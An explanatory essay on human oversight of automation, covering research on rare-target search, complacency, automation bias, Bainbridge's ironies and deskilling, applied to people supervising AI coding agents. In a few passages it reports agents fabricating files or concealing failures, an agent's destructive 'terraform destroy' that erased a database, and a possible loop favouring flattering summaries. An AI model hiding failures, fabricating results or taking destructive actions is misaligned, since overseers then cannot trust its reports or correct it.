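At the lowest rate, each person faced only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists in email than of its exact size. It also shows that the effect isn't limited to looking for shapes.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in teams of people and machines. A better spam filter makes attacks rarer, which makes the person reading the filtered email worse at catching the ones that remain. The filter can still be worth having. Suppose that, without it, 200 of 1,000 emails are attacks and the reader misses 10 percent of them, or 20. With the filter, 10 attacks remain and the reader misses 30 percent, or 3. The filter reduces successful attacks by a factor of about seven, but someone who assumed the reader would still miss only 10 percent would have expected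 a factor of twenty.

Likewise, if a developer makes an agent's damaging commands rarer, the total damage can fall even while the supervisor catches a smaller share of them. It would be a mistake to assume that supervisors will catch the same share of errors at work as they do in a test where errors are frequent.

### Adding test targets

If screeners miss targets because they are rare, one remedy is to add fake ones. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called *threat image projection*. It inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test. Agencies use the results mainly for training and for monitoring individual screeners, according to Becker and colleagues. A screener whose monthly score is too low must take remedial training. These uses don't show whether the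 fake weapons also help screeners find real ones.

Wolfe and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2007. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags. In the bursts, half the bags contained a target and the searchers got feedback on their performance. They missed no larger a share of targets when targets were rare than they did during the bursts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the bursts as the only one of seven remedies in that study that worked. The others included working in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. The improvement came with more false alarms, and the searchers' sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe report that later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer found gains in sensitivity too, but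 the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

Becker and colleagues spread the tests throughout the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls at 10 percent prevalence. Adding 50 test displays to 250 real ones helped them find more of the real targets, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Spreading the tests out worked as well as bunching them together.

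In a second experiment, participants looked for both a T and an O, but for some of them every test contained the same letter. Those participants got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested a reason. The tests led people to look first at shapes resembling the letter that the tests most often contained, but did not make them inspect more of the display. Wolfe and colleagues had seen a similar limit in 2007, when frequent tools helped people find a rare tool but frequent water bottles did not help them find rare guns.

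Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They compared test images with the double reading used in Australian breast screening, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image, and readers spent the time saved on test images, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4 to 44 percent. Chen and Howe told participants about the tests in advance, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. Participants became readier to report a target, with more hits but also more false alarms, and neither of two experiments gave convincing evidence of higher sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their study was small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, and they tested whether test images were better than a second reader, a harder standard than whether they help at all.

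A lower criterion can still be worthwhile when misses are much worse than false alarms, as the last row of the table shows. But lowering it takes many tests. With 10,000 bags and 100 weapons, raising prevalence to 10 percent would require adding 1,000 bags with fake weapons, and raising it to 50 percent would require adding 9,800. People may also spend longer on each image. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent with test images, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

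Many companies already test their staff with fake malicious emails. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report a campaign with more than 50,000 Walmart employees, in which the click rate was 7.22 percent and the report rate was 16.81 percent. In at least three-quarters of cases, the employee neither clicked nor reported, and someone who ignores an email may never have judged whether it was dangerous. The campaign compared different warning signs in the emails, so it can't show whether the tests made people better at spotting real attacks.

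No one appears to have published a trial of inserting test targets to help people review AI output. This would be easy to try with permission prompts, since the software could show a dangerous command and discard it whatever the user answered. For an agent that issues 200 commands a day, one in a thousand of them harmful, 22 test commands a day would raise prevalence to 10 percent. Choosing the test commands would be harder, because Becker and colleagues' second experiment suggests that if they all deleted files, the supervisor would get better at catching deletions but might still approve a command that sent a password to a stranger.

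## The flight-simulator experiments on complacency

The searchers in the baggage experiments looked at every image because searching was their only job. A pilot using an autopilot has other work and must decide how often to check the autopilot. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that people in this position miss failures through complacency.

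### Three tasks at once

Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did two tasks by hand, keeping a drifting marker on target with a joystick (tracking) and pumping fuel between tanks (fuel management). An automatic monitor did the third task, watching the engine for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

The monitor's reliability was the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants whose monitor had constant reliability detected far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants whose monitor had changing reliability.

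It would be easy to conclude that people relax when a machine is good. But the comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and some of the constant monitors were consistently poor. A monitor that suddenly gets worse gives people a reason to look at it again, while a constant one never does. (The reliability of agents changes too, when their makers release new models, but not every ten minutes.)

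The 20-minute delay resembles the vigilance decrement, but time on watch can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had watched for the same length of time.

The other main result was that workload affected detection. When people only had to watch the engine, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. They could evidently recognise failures, but they missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

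The monitor in these sessions failed repeatedly, whereas real automation may go months without failing. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore studied a single failure in a session. People were more likely to miss it when they had other tasks to do, and when it came late in the session rather than early. People who faced a late failure had both watched for longer and seen the automation work for longer, and either could explain the effect of timing.

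### Experts, practice and instructions

Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. Experience therefore doesn't protect people who supervise automation at work, most of whom have far more of it than laboratory volunteers. Automation bias also affects both experts and beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. It can affect teams too, so adding a second supervisor won't necessarily prevent it.

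In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey suggest why practice might even make complacency worse. Each time an automated aid gives correct advice, its user trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. When nothing bad happens, the user learns that the effort was unnecessary and checks even less next time. On this account, a developer would check an agent less after a year of using it than at the start.

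The same account predicts that a failure will reverse the process. It also assumes that the user is wrong to check less, which critics of the early experiments did not accept.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Someone with several tasks can look at only one at a time, so checking the engine takes time away from steering. The best rate of checking depends on how often the engine fails, how much harm a missed failure does, and how much checking disrupts the other tasks. A person who checks at that rate will still miss some failures.

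Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and then disappears, and the best schedule is one brief glance every 30 seconds. A supervisor who follows the schedule will see only a third of the faults. To show complacency, a researcher must therefore show that the supervisor looked less often than the best schedule required. Looking more often is also a mistake, which Moray called scepticism.

This objection weakens the 1993 results, because detection rates don't measure how often people looked. It also offers another explanation for why people who only watched the engine did well. Looking took no time away from other tasks, so an ideal supervisor would look constantly and catch nearly everything. The difference between constant and changing monitors is harder to explain this way, because both groups had the same competing tasks. Still, people with a changing monitor might have watched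 it too closely and steered badly as a result.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's work. Suppose one step in 500 contains an error, and checking a step costs $1 of the supervisor's time and finds 80 percent of errors. The average value of a check is

value = 0.8 × (1/500) × cost of an error.

If an error costs $200, a check is worth $0.32, which is less than the check costs. If an error costs $5,000, a check is worth $8. A check breaks even when an error costs $625. For an agent that takes 200 steps a day, the average daily costs are as follows.

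| Cost of an error | Value of one check | Daily cost with no checks | Daily cost with every step checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.32 | $80 | $216 |
| $625 | $1.00 | $250 | $250 |
| $5,000 | $8.00 | $2,000 | $600 |

A supervisor who approves everything unread misses every error in all three rows. Skipping the reading saves $136 a day in the first row, where Moray and Inagaki would not call it complacency, but wastes $1,400 a day in the last row.

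In practice, errors also cost more at some steps than at others. Suppose a day has 200 steps, and an error would cost $5,000 at 20 of them and $200 at the other 180. Checking the 20 costs $20 and prevents $160 of damage on average, while checking the other 180 costs $180 and prevents about $58. The best supervisor therefore leaves 90% of the steps unchecked, which an observer might well mistake for carelessness.

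The calculation is simple only because it assumes that the supervisor knows the error rate. If one step in 500 contains an error, 37 percent of supervisors will see no errors in their first 500 steps. They can't tell this agent from one that errs once in 5,000 steps. When errors cost $5,000, a check is worth $8 with the first agent and only $0.80 with the second, so the same clean record could justify checking every step or checking none. Silent defects make the problem worse because the record can look clean even when errors have occurred.

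Some decisions are clear even without a good estimate of the error rate. Before Grigorev let his agent run `terraform destroy`, he could have asked for a list of what the command would delete. If checking took $1 of his time and had an 80 percent chance of revealing a mistake that would cost $5,000, it was worth doing unless the chance of a mistake was below one in 4,000. After the failed run earlier that evening, he had good reason to think the chance was higher.

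### Measuring how people check

To answer Moray and Inagaki, researchers need to know how often people check and how often they should. Eye tracking can measure how often they do check. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) describes an experiment in which 96 people supervised automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent and looked at all three about equally. If the displays had handled equal numbers of events, someone who divided their attention in proportion to the failures would have given 60 percent to the least reliable display and 10 percent to the most reliable.

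By that standard, participants looked too little at the worst display and too much at the best, whereas complacent participants would have looked too little at the best. They detected failures about equally well on all three displays, and less well when the workload was high. They may not have become complacent because they saw all three displays at once, so the poor ones kept reminding them that automation fails. Even the best display was far less reliable than the agent in the example, which gets 99.8 percent of steps right.

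The kind of failure mattered more than the automation's reliability. The automation could miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and participants overlooked about two and a half times as many misses as false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because they leave the display looking normal, while a false alarm gives people something to examine. An agent's final report that omits a problem can also look normal.

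*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a way to calculate how often people should have looked at each task in a flight simulation with one automated task. Eye tracking doesn't establish this. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so what people did can be compared with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave mixed results. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that had a higher penalty than the others' monitoring, as complacency would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if growing trust had caused the problem.

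In this model, the automation's reliability doesn't change the best strategy, but in the dollar example, checking becomes less valuable as errors become rarer. Whether someone counts as complacent therefore depends partly on the costs the researcher assumes.

Other researchers have made the checks easier to record. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so every check left a record. Meanwhile, they had to write down a reading every minute and respond to a symbol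 that appeared at unpredictable times.

The researchers identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and measured what share of them each student opened. The average was 60 percent. After the aid had diagnosed 11 faults correctly, it gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair. On the first nine faults, when the aid was still working properly, the students who later caught the false diagnosis opened 89 percent of the necessary readings, while the others opened 49 percent. Incomplete checking therefore preceded and predicted the error, which is better evidence of complacency than the error alone.

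It is still not a full answer to Moray and Inagaki, because the standard was a complete check of every diagnosis, however long it took. As the dollar example shows, a complete check isn't always worthwhile, so a student who skipped some readings was not necessarily checking less than was optimal.

### Looking without seeing

A fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had done a complete check, opening every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. To find out why, Reichenbach and colleagues ran a later version of the simulation with 88 engineering students. The program stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a false diagnosis at the end of the session, and the researchers then asked what the student had seen.

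Only 11 of the 88 accepted it, far fewer than in the earlier experiment. Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have looked without taking in what was on the screen. A count of clicks would have missed their mistake, just as a count of the files a developer opened before approving a change would miss a similar one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the 80 percent in the dollar example is not fixed and may be much lower for someone who goes through the usual steps while thinking about something else.

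The same experiment tested whether a longer run of successes makes people more complacent. Some students saw the aid give 5 correct diagnoses before the final false one, and others saw 20. Among those who had not seen it fail before, 6 of 22 accepted the false diagnosis after the short run and 3 of 22 after the long one. The difference was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Students who saw the long run trusted the aid more as the run went on, but did not check less from one half-hour to the next.

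Bahner and colleagues also found no change in checking over the first nine faults. These results and the sampling model cast doubt on the idea that each success reduces checking a little further, at least within a couple of hours. People may settle on a level of checking early and keep to it. An effect that builds up over months of daily use would not appear in experiments this short.

Relying on one automated system to check another creates a further problem. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) concerns a simulated task in which people look for aircraft at risk of conflict. A simpler form of automation highlighted aircraft to examine, while a more advanced form did more of the task. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the advanced form's failures, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting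 to direct their search. Having both forms could help when only the advanced one fails, but could do harm when both fail. Likewise, a developer who inspects only the files mentioned in an agent's summary will miss errors in any other file.

### Handing the task back

One way to make people check automation more effectively is to have them do the automated task themselves for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants again did tracking and fuel management by hand while the engine task was automated.

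In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had so far fallen below a set standard took it over. Control groups left the engine to the automation throughout. All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken over the engine detected significantly more failures for the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment.

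The result shows that the poor monitoring was reversible, but not why. Doing the task by hand may have reminded people what a normal engine looks like, or shown them that malfunctions were common. It may also have worked only as an interruption, like those in Mackworth's and Jenkins's experiments. A control group that stopped for ten minutes to do something unrelated would have helped separate these explanations.

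Ten minutes of manual work in 90 also gives up roughly a ninth of the time the automation would have saved on the engine task. Handing the task back only to people who monitor poorly reduces that loss, but identifying them requires knowing which failures they missed. Experimenters know this because they create the failures. An employer would have to plant some, as airports plant fake weapons to test their screeners.

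### Letting trainees see failures

The other remedy is to let people see the automation fail before they depend on it. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper tested this in an earlier spacecraft experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise. They told all their trainees that the aid could fail, but gave only some of them false diagnoses during training. The trainees who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did not check the system any more often when the aid reported no fault.

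Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure, missed alarms. During training, the aid gave only correct diagnoses, but for about half of the students it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. The experimenter made sure that these students learned of both misses. The other students saw no failures, but both groups had received an explicit warning to cross-check the system. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

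| | Only warned of failures | Saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no fault was reported | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The training made a large difference to whether students noticed the aid's first missed alarm, but almost none to whether they noticed the second. By then, the students who had only received a warning had also seen the aid miss an alarm, and had apparently learned from that one failure what the others learned in training. The advantage of training is that the first failure does no harm. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Students who noticed the first missed alarm hadn't checked measurably more than those who overlooked it, so it isn't clear that extra checking explains the difference.

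Seeing missed alarms did not change how thoroughly students checked diagnoses, and both groups were about equally likely to accept the false one. The trainees learned to look for the kind of failure they had seen, like the searchers who got better only at finding the letter that appeared in their tests. Bahner and colleagues point out that people can trust one function of a machine and distrust another. Training for people who supervise agents might therefore need to include both bad recommendations and omissions.

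Reichenbach and colleagues found that an early failure can have a lasting effect on how carefully people check an automated aid. Half of their 88 students saw the aid give a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, two of these 44 accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail earlier. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings before accepting correct diagnoses, compared with 92 percent for the others. This gap did not shrink, even though the trust of those who had seen the failure slowly recovered. They did not take significantly longer to decide.

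These results qualify the 2010 review's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias. All the students had heard the warning to cross-check, but in the first of these experiments most still accepted a false diagnosis. Experience of the right kind of failure reduced the number who made that mistake, though some still made it. How long the benefit would last outside the laboratory is unknown, since two hours and 20 correct diagnoses are far less than the months of successful work a developer may see before an agent makes a serious mistake.

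## Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of readiness to take over

A supervisor who notices a failure must then fix it, but a person who has spent months watching a machine do the work may have become worse at doing it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She used earlier studies, mainly of chemical and similar plants, to reason about what happens to the people who remain after a company automates their work, and reported no new experiment.

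### The operator's remaining work

Designers who automate a plant may see its operators as unreliable and inefficient, and want to do without them. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. First, designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major cause of trouble in operation, though she admitted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them because they are hard to interpret. Second, designers who try to get rid of the operator still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

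The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires physical skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has been monitoring for years may handle the plant like a beginner. If a reading then looks wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a poor one. The operator also takes over when the plant is already behaving unusually, which calls for more skill than normal running.

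Taking over also requires general knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. She compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Classroom teaching can't replace practice, because people who don't practice understand little of what they're taught and soon forget it. She worried that the automated plants of her day worked as well as they did because former manual operators were monitoring them, and that the next generation of operators would never have run a plant by hand.

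The last requirement is knowing what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran a plant manually sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time for this and must act on very little information.

A person can have one of these problems without the others. Grigorev, who lost his database to a coding agent, knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but he lacked up-to-date knowledge. He didn't know that the agent had replaced the state file, and he couldn't have learned this from more practice with Terraform.

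Bainbridge's remedies for operators' lack of current knowledge depended on how quickly someone must act. She recommended an automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a plant can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is enough. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Aircraft are a harder case because they can't be shut down in flight. Most coding agents are easy to stop, which removes much of the urgency, although stopping one halfway through a database change may leave the database in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

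### Why an alarm moves the problem

Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it looked, even though it requires no action until something goes wrong. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and concluded that nobody can monitor for unlikely faults. Her conclusion overstates the evidence, because people in vigilance experiments often still detected at least half of the signals late in a watch. But a plant whose operators miss half the faults is unsafe, so she was right that it needs an automatic alarm.

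An alarm can also fail, and then someone has to notice that it has stopped working. An operator is unlikely to be checking an alarm that has worked properly for years. If a controller develops ten faults a year and an operator notices eight of them unaided, the operator misses two a year. If the company then installs an alarm that detects 95 percent of faults, and the operator relies on it completely, they miss only one every two years. The alarm is clearly worth having, but the operator now catches none of the faults it misses. A second alarm to check the first would reduce the number again, as long as one breakdown couldn't disable both, but someone would still have to notice if the second alarm failed. The same applies when a company uses a program to check an agent's commands.

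Other remedies have similar problems. A screen could show the correct value of each variable next to the actual one, but a computer that can calculate the correct values can also compare them and raise the alarm itself. And if the computer rarely fails, the operator won't watch the screen. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep their attention on the plant, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

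Bainbridge considered another problem more serious. Companies automate a task because a machine can do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator, and weighs them faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. That judgement isn't a good test if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task.

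This argument is strongest when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, but checking is often easier. A developer who could not have written a sorting program can still run it and see whether the list comes out in order. Running a program is much less help in judging whether it is secure, because an insecure program can work perfectly until someone attacks it.

Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer work at a pace and by methods the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. An agent's trace partly meets this demand because it is in ordinary language. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce long, dense records faster than people can read them, and that the reasons agents state don't always match what drove their actions.

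She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller can keep the level steady in a slowly leaking tank by pumping in more liquid, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the pump can no longer keep up. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual activity, such as a pump working harder than normal. Agents can hide faults similarly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task replaced missing sources with others or fabricated files.

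Bainbridge doubted that giving people more to check would always help. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

Some operators refused to be monitors. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She thought the operators had good reasons, because monitoring is boring and carries great responsibility, yet gives people little chance to develop the skills it requires.

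### Measuring the cost of taking over

Bainbridge's argument predicts the slower recovery that researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this prediction in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, an early type of AI program that gives recommendations. Some had more control over the decisions than others. When the expert system failed and everyone had to decide alone, people with poor situation awareness took longer.

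Full automation reduced awareness more than partial automation did. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of flight-deck research, cites this as evidence that intermediate automation can make up for the loss. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people were passively taking in results instead of working them out themselves. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, since people don't forget how to make such decisions during a single experiment.

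Researchers use *degree of automation* to mean the share of a task that a machine does. The degree is higher when the machine chooses an action than when it only gathers information, and higher still when it also carries out the action. For example, an agent that lists the files a developer should look at has a low degree of automation, while one that edits the files and publishes the result has a high degree.

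*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 studies of this kind. Each study compared different degrees of automation and measured performance on the automated task. Each also measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one, so some may not have measured performance after the failure. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they had less situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. Wickens calls this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

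Despite this trade-off, more automation can still be the better choice. Consider an agent that can either propose a change to a database or make the change itself. Letting it make the change saves the developer two minutes when it works but adds three hours of repairs when it fails, so the developer breaks even at one failure in 91 changes. If the agent fails only once in 500 changes, the developer saves more than 13 hours over those 500. The worst possible failure matters as well as the average one, because an agent might permanently delete a company's only copy of its records.

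*User Centered Design (VII)* also credits the meta-analysis with finding a decline in manual skill. Three of the four people who carried it out later summarised the results, and they mention performance after failures and situation awareness, but not skill. The distinction matters because a person can lose awareness within minutes and regain it by reading about what happened, but needs practice to rebuild a skill.

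### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Nearly all of the 18 studies were done in laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out test procedures manually and with help from a computerised system at three degrees of automation.

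The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected changes in workload or in how well the crews handled failures. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised five objections. The most important is that the automation never failed during the test. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions, whereas good automation that is working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

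They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. The researchers had asked operators how important various readings were at that moment, but not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Knowing what matters depends partly on general training, so a high score might reflect the crew's training more than its alertness.

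The remaining objections concern what the study could have detected. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improves that performance when it works, as the model predicts. It had only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. Operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

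The small number of crews can explain why the study found no effect on failures, but it is a weak explanation for situation awareness, which changed in the opposite direction from the prediction. Wickens and colleagues have to rely on their criticism of the measure to account for that result. The criticism is a reasonable basis for discounting the result, but it does not show that the crews' awareness of the plant's actual state declined.

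In a reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that their own meta-analysis included too few studies of real operators doing complex work, and call the question open. The two sides are close to agreeing that laboratory evidence supports the trade-off but that nobody has yet shown convincingly that it holds for professionals.

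The objection about the valve is also relevant to agents. A developer might use an agent to find out why a server crashed. If the agent works properly, the nuclear study gives some reason to expect that it won't hurt the developer's handling of the crash. If the agent caused the crash, the situation is closer to the laboratory studies, and the developer may be slower to understand the problem than someone who had made the changes by hand.

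### Losing a skill

Experiments on taking over from automation usually last a few hours, so they reveal little about what happens to skill over months or years. Researchers have studied these longer-term effects in professions that automated earlier.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a flight simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation and also by hand. Their skills in controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments had mostly held up, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

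Bainbridge had expected both physical and mental skills to fade, but these results suggest that physical skills last better, at least among experienced pilots. This is a concern for people who supervise agents, because their work is almost entirely mental. Casner and colleagues did find signs that pilots retained their mental skills better if they kept their minds on the flight while the automation was flying. But they did not measure the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so it may be that pilots who are good at navigation find it easier to stay interested in it.

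In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, before and after automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Several clinics had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients after the system was introduced than before.

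This is some of the most direct evidence that using AI can make experts worse at working without it. But the study was observational, so nobody assigned clinics or patients at random. If the patients examined without AI in the later period were healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if they missed no more than before. A heavier workload could also have made the examinations less thorough.

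Even if the AI system did cause the drop, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma. They may have grown used to waiting for the system to point one out, and so searched the screen less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few days of unassisted work, while a lost skill would take longer to recover. Testing the doctors again after several weeks without the system would help distinguish the two.

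### Never learning it

A developer may miss an error in an AI agent's code because they have forgotten how to find bugs unaided, much as a pilot can forget how to navigate. A developer who has used AI since their first day at work may miss the same error because they never learned how. Developers who have lost the skill need practice, but those who never had it need to be taught.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to complete coding tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to the developers. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had learned about the library. The developers who had used the assistant scored lower, and on average they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

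The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that a person reviewing an agent's work needs most. Developers who asked the assistant about concepts, or had it explain the code it had written, tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it do the work. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who did better may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

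Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, but it doesn't show that people lose skills, because the developers did not know the library beforehand. The assistant in the experiment answered questions, whereas an agent can do the whole task, and a developer who hands over the whole task may learn even less. The experiment also covered only a single session, and someone who uses a library every day for a year has many more chances to learn it.

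Failure to learn may be the harder problem for an employer to spot. Experienced developers who start using agents can rely for some time on what they already know, just as Bainbridge thought automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators. The difficulty appears when those developers leave. Their replacements may have produced just as much working code but be unable to review an agent's work without help, and an employer couldn't tell this from their output.

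### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent requires attention, judgement and expertise in the task, and that using agents erodes all three. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, makes much the same case. Its main example is a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually becomes worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article has no data on anyone's loss of skill.

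Mitchell and colleagues cite far more research, but it supports some steps of their argument much better than others. The first step is that people who use AI lose skills or fail to develop them. The colonoscopy study, which they cite, is direct evidence about AI, though not about agents. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim that people fail to develop skills. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people show less brain connectivity when they write essays with a language model. This is weaker evidence, because less connectivity while writing an essay doesn't establish that someone will later miss an error.

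The next step in the argument is that supervising an agent makes people passive and leaves them with a poor grasp of the work. This step has some support from people who use agents. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had become distant from the code they had to review. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But the interviews can't show how many errors these developers missed, or whether they would have caught more if they had written the code themselves.

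The argument also requires that supervisors with less skill and awareness catch fewer of an agent's errors. Endsley and Kiris's experiment makes this plausible, since people with poor situation awareness were slower to recover when the automation failed. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment that tracks whether people who supervise agents get worse at finding errors over time.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop. Companies often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve of their work. A tired supervisor may approve any plan that reads well. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would encourage supervisors to read even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this loop "potential". Studies they cite have found that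 people prefer models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures, but neither finding shows that careless approvals by supervisors caused an agent to behave this way.

Another problem with the slogan is that it doesn't separate delegating work from checking it. In the colonoscopy and coding studies, people handed part of a task to a machine, and that may be why they did worse without it. Checking the machine's work may slow the loss of skill. Developers get some practice at reading code if they read everything an agent writes, but not if they accept it unread. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight also seemed to retain more of their mental skills. If this is right, delegation erodes the overseer's skills, and careful oversight partly counters that.

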